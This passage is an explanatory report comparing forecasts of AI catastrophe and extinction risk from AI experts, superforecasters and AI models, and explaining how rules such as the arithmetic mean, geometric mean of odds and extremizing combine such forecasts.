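Surveys of AI researchers are a useful check on the XPT's experts because they can sample from a defined list. The best-known one surveyed 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences and journals in autumn 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, so the median was at least 10% on one wording and below 10% on another. These outcomes need not involve any deaths, so the researchers may not have been more worried about extinction than the XPT's AI experts. But even if worried people were more likely to reply, high estimates were clearly common outside the small community that works on AI safety.

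Groups chosen for forecasting skill also disagree with each other. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records in online contests, put a 25% chance on a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first. People could survive a takeover, so this isn't directly comparable with the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, but the definition probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The Metaculus crowd's 1.9%, for an AI failure that kills more than 95% of humanity, falls between the estimates of the two XPT groups. People with good forecasting records can evidently hold very different views of AI risk. However, Samotsvety's members chose their own team, and because they work together, the thirteen may share the same errors.

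### How the gap grows with the size of the disaster

Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers for an AI accident that kills 50 people and for an epidemic that kills 100,000, but for a nuclear war that kills 10 million, the experts' estimate was five times the superforecasters'. The larger gap for the deadliest event could be a coincidence, because the three events concern different subjects, but in the XPT the gap also grew with the death toll within a single subject. For nuclear war, the XPT experts' estimate was twice the superforecasters' when the outcome was the death of a tenth of humanity, and more than seven times as high when it was extinction. For AI, the ratio rose from 5.6 to 7.9 between the same two outcomes.

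Mild disagreement about each stage of a disaster would produce this pattern, since extinction takes more stages than a smaller catastrophe. The pattern doesn't hold for natural disasters such as asteroids, where the two groups agreed even about the risk of extinction.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's panelists disagreed in their written explanations about whether a catastrophe would ever reach a tenth of the population, and some expected earlier incidents to prompt governments to step in first. Their forecasts imply roughly a one-in-three chance that this idea will be tested by 2035, since both groups thought that if the smaller kind of AI disaster happens by 2050, there is a 50% chance it happens by 2035.

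## How can the two groups' forecasts be weighed and combined?

The XPT's superforecasters put the risk of AI extinction at 0.38%, and its AI experts put it at 3%. The mean of the two forecasts is 1.69%, while the geometric mean of their odds, another common way to combine forecasts, gives 1.07%. In the later debate among 22 people, the sceptics finished at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%. The mean of those forecasts is 10.06%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.70%.

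### The main pooling rules

A pooling rule is a fixed formula that turns several probabilities into one. The arithmetic mean adds them up and divides by the number of forecasters. The median is the middle answer, or the average of the middle two. The geometric mean of odds multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the root (the square root for two people, the cube root for three) and converts the result back to a probability. For the XPT, this is

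√(0.00381 × 0.0309) = 0.0109, or a probability of 1.07%

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that this rule is most naturally seen as an ordinary average of log odds (the logarithms of the odds). On that scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as long as the step from 1% to 9%.

The rules respond very differently to extreme answers. Suppose five people forecast a disaster.

| Forecasts | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
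|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 3%, 20% | 0.4% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| The highest rises to 40% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 1.1% |
| The lowest falls to 0.001% | 0.4% | 4.7% | 0.4% |

For rare events, the arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest forecasts. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both very high and very low forecasts, and a single forecast of exactly zero makes it zero regardless of the others. At least one XPT participant gave that forecast for human extinction from AI by 2030. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are, which is one reason to use it for a tournament with some careless answers.

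### Situations that suit each rule

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows when each formula gives the correct probability. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and 80% if she means the one in Massachusetts. If you have no idea which she means, the correct probability is the arithmetic mean, 55%. The XPT is similar if you believe one group has the right picture of AI but have no idea which.

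If you think instead that both groups are trying to reach the same best estimate, and that each is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low, their errors are symmetrical in log odds and the geometric mean of odds is the better choice. Both descriptions of the XPT are reasonable, so the choice of rule depends partly on why you think the groups disagree.

If the sceptics and the concerned group agree on how much new evidence should change the odds, the geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether they update before or after pooling their forecasts. Suppose they agree that a discovery should multiply the odds of catastrophe by four. The geometric mean gives 6.5% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 25% if they update first and 31% if they pool first.

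But when the geometric mean of odds is used to pool forecasts for separate causes, the results may not add up to the total risk, as *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out. Suppose Ann puts 3% on extinction from AI and 0.03% on extinction from nuclear war, while Ben reverses the two figures. They agree that the total is 3.03%. Pooling each cause by the geometric mean of odds gives about 0.3% for each, or only 0.6% in total. Arithmetic means would add up to 3.03%.

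### Extremizing

Forecasters who each know something different should often be more confident as a group than any of them is alone. *Extremizing* raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which moves the probability away from 50%. With a power of 2.5, 60% becomes 73% and 40% becomes 27%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why moving a combined forecast further from 50% can help. One reason applies only to the arithmetic mean. If the best possible forecast is 99%, a mistaken forecaster can be at most one point too high but may be fifty points too low, so mistakes pull the average toward the middle. The other reason applies to every rule for combining forecasts. A sensible forecaster who knows she is missing information keeps her forecast closer to 50%, and the average of such forecasts is too cautious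 because the group as a whole is missing much less. If her caution multiplies her log odds by 0.4, raising the odds to the power 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 reverses it.

Tests on ordinary questions broadly support the geometric mean of odds. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The plain geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean and the median. An extremized version, which raises the combined odds to a power above 1 to push the forecast away from 50%, had the best score. The best power was uncertain, somewhere between 1.2 and 3.9.

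Later evidence for extremizing is weaker. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, the Brier scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) were 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Extremizing with a power of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score and worsened the logarithmic score. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved every rule by at least 0.013, so deciding whose forecasts to count mattered more than the formula. Baron and colleagues also found data in which the best power was below 1, presumably because people had been overconfident. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for a closely related average, that extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to hurt when forecasters have different information, but can still hurt.

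### Rare events

These tests provide little evidence about how to combine extinction forecasts, because the rules give nearly the same answer in the middle of the probability scale. For forecasts of 30% and 60%, the arithmetic mean is 45% and the geometric mean of odds is 44.5%. But for forecasts of 0.12% and 20%, switching from the geometric mean of odds to the arithmetic mean multiplies the odds by more than six, as much as quite strong evidence would.

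Extremizing goes badly wrong here. A power of 2.5 turns the XPT's 1.07% into about 0.0012%, some 300 times lower than the superforecasters' own median. The formula assumes that people shade their forecasts toward 50%, but hardly anyone starts from an even chance of extinction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that the correction should more precisely push away from a prior probability. With a milder power of 1.5, the result depends on which prior you choose:

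- Starting from 50%, the pooled forecast falls from 1.07% to 0.11%.
- Starting from 10%, it falls to 0.34%.
- Starting from 0.1%, it rises to 3.5%.

An analyst who extremizes therefore has to settle the base rate first, and the two groups could not agree on it. The XPT's participants had also spent months sharing what they knew, which left less private information for extremizing to recover. For these reasons, it is better not to extremize their forecasts.

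### Setting the weights

All the figures so far weight the two groups equally. The best-known alternative is Roger Cooke's method, which weights experts by their performance on test questions. He asks them about quantities in their own field that he knows and they don't, and each expert gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Experts get weight if their ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time, and more if the ranges are also narrow. Those whose ranges miss far too often get no weight.

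The 38 resolved XPT questions could serve as a rough test of this kind. The groups tied overall, which suggests equal weights. With a middling allowance for overlap, the four AI results favoured the experts by about 10 to 1, which would give them a weight of 91% under Bayes' rule. But those four results were about what AI can do, so the weight should apply only to that part of the forecast. If following the experts on AI progress gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2070, multiplying it by the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction given AGI yields 0.6%, while using the experts' 6% yields 3.6%.

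Relying on the superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores would instead lower the combined forecast. This subgroup, which best predicted other participants' answers, gave a median of about 0.09%. Using that figure in place of the 0.38% median for all superforecasters halves the geometric mean of odds, to 0.53%, but lowers the arithmetic mean only from 1.69% to 1.55%. The case for using the lower figure is weak, because participants who agreed with the superforecasters could predict their answers more easily.

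You might also correct for who took part. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. Suppose, for illustration, that those experts averaged 5% and the rest averaged 1%, for an overall average of 2.7%. If only a tenth of the whole field had attended a meetup, reweighting to match the field would lower the average to 1.4%. This correction would be a mistake if the attendees are more worried because they have studied the problem longer.

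The size of each group should hardly affect its weight. Pooling the forecasts of all 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts who answered the extinction question would give the superforecasters three quarters of the weight. But when people share sources and make similar mistakes, the average of 88 forecasts is hardly more accurate than the average of 29.

### Two defensible sets of weights

A reader might give the experts three quarters of the weight because they know the subject and did better on the AI questions, or give the superforecasters three quarters because they have proven records and the experts were an unrepresentative sample. The table applies both weightings to the XPT and, for comparison, to the later debate.

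| Forecasts | Rule | 75% to the more worried group | Equal weights | 75% to the less worried group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT: 0.38% and 3% | Arithmetic mean | 2.3% | 1.69% | 1.0% |
| XPT: 0.38% and 3% | Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 1.07% | 0.6% |
| Later debate: 0.12% and 20% | Arithmetic mean | 15% | 10.06% | 5.1% |
| Later debate: 0.12% and 20% | Geometric mean of odds | 6.2% | 1.70% | 0.5% |

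The highest answer is less than four times the lowest for the XPT, but 33 times the lowest for the later debate. The 22 participants in that debate are also a poor basis for any pooled figure, because the organisers chose them because their views were far apart. Inviting slightly calmer or more alarmed people would have changed the result even if no one had learned anything new about AI.

### Ranges and separate scenarios

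Reporting both figures is often more useful than pooling them. A pooled 1% could mean that everyone forecasts 1%, or that half forecast 0.1% and half forecast 9%. Finding out who is right is much more valuable in the second case.

Another option is to ask for a separate forecast for each way AI might develop. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Their overall figure was 5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Someone who thinks rapid progress is already under way can use the 10% figure without working out how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

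### When the disagreement changes a decision

Suppose a policy would remove one hundredth of whatever risk of AI extinction exists. Count the loss from extinction as 8 billion lives at $1 million each, which is low by the standards of US agencies and leaves out future generations. The expected benefit is then

probability of extinction × 0.01 × $8,000 trillion

| Probability used | Expected benefit | Worth $100 billion? | Worth $1 trillion? | Worth $5 trillion? |
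|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $0.3 trillion | Yes | No | No |
| 1.07% (geometric mean of odds) | $0.9 trillion | Yes | No | No |
| 1.69% (arithmetic mean) | $1.4 trillion | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3% (AI experts) | $2.4 trillion | Yes | Yes | No |

The decision about the cheapest and most expensive versions doesn't depend on which group is right. At $1 trillion, the policy breaks even at a probability of 1.25%, which lies between the two groups' forecasts and also between the results of the two pooling rules. Buying it would waste about $0.7 trillion if the superforecasters are right, and rejecting it would forgo $1.4 trillion if the experts are. Someone who thinks each group is equally likely to be right should therefore buy it. Using the arithmetic mean leads to the same decision because the expected benefit is proportional to the probability.

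The calculation assumes that the policy works. If one person thinks it removes a hundredth of the risk and another thinks a thousandth, their disagreement matters more than the one between the two XPT groups.

The participants' own priorities suggest that some choices are easy. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 additional researchers. But when the institute asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters' answers after the tournament put nuclear war first and AI second. They seem to have favored AI for the extra resources because they thought it was underfunded, rather than because they thought it was the greatest danger.

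### Forecasts by AI systems

AI models now provide a third set of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), launched in September, collects weekly estimates from leading models of the probability of various disasters. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits its forecasts with a short explanation. The first published set came from GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which the institute picked for their scores on an index of AI capability. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the models' forecasts.

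| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The headline figure is their median, 6%, so the middle two forecasts averaged 6% and the arithmetic mean of all four was 5.25%. The median would still have been 6% if Opus 5 had forecast 0.001%.

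AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI progress. When AI capability in March 2027 was assumed to be at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the risk forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.7%.

### How accurate AI forecasters are

On ordinary questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274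 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the choice of forecasters matters for bots as well as people.

De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents also held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer contest in August. He works with a company that makes one of these agents, but a year earlier he had written that such systems could not compete with the best human forecasters.

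Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares current AI with superforecasters who answered in 2024, worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round for the autumn. The Metaculus result doesn't have this problem because people and bots answered the same new questions.

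Another objection, which matters more for extinction, is that a forecaster can score very well on many ForecastBench questions by copying the market price supplied with them. Human extinction has no trustworthy market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested the forecasters on the questions with market prices and found that none reliably beat the price they were given. That includes the superforecasters, so the finding doesn't show that people are better than AI.

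Forecasters can also score well on ordinary questions with habits that are harmful for rare events. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review, found that among the winners of one bot tournament, those that set a minimum and maximum for their forecasts tended to score higher. A minimum of 1% has almost no effect on scores for election questions, but it makes a one-in-a-thousand disaster look ten times too likely. AIRO's models evidently have no such minimum, since they put the probability of an AI catastrophe within twelve months at 0.01%. But we can't tell from good scores on election questions whether that figure should be 0.001%.

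*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes two further weaknesses. First, when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the researchers Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Second, even a good conditional forecast may not reveal a cause. If AIRO's models forecast more risk in worlds with faster progress, the progress itself could be dangerous, or a race between companies could be causing both. The institute is studying this difference with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

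The other weakness is in forecasting AI progress, which both AI and human forecasters have underestimated. In early summer 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and it did.

AIRO's 12.3% forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is close to the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022, and its 19% for a catastrophe from any cause is close to their 20%. The models may have produced these figures independently, but they also have access to the tournament's results. Pooling the XPT groups' forecasts of an AI catastrophe, 2.13% and 12%, by the geometric mean of odds gives 5.2%. Adding AIRO as a third forecast with equal weight raises this to 6.9% and the median from 7.1% to 12%. If the models are mostly reproducing the experts' forecasts, AIRO and the experts should together get the weight of one forecast, which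 returns the geometric mean of odds to 5.2%.
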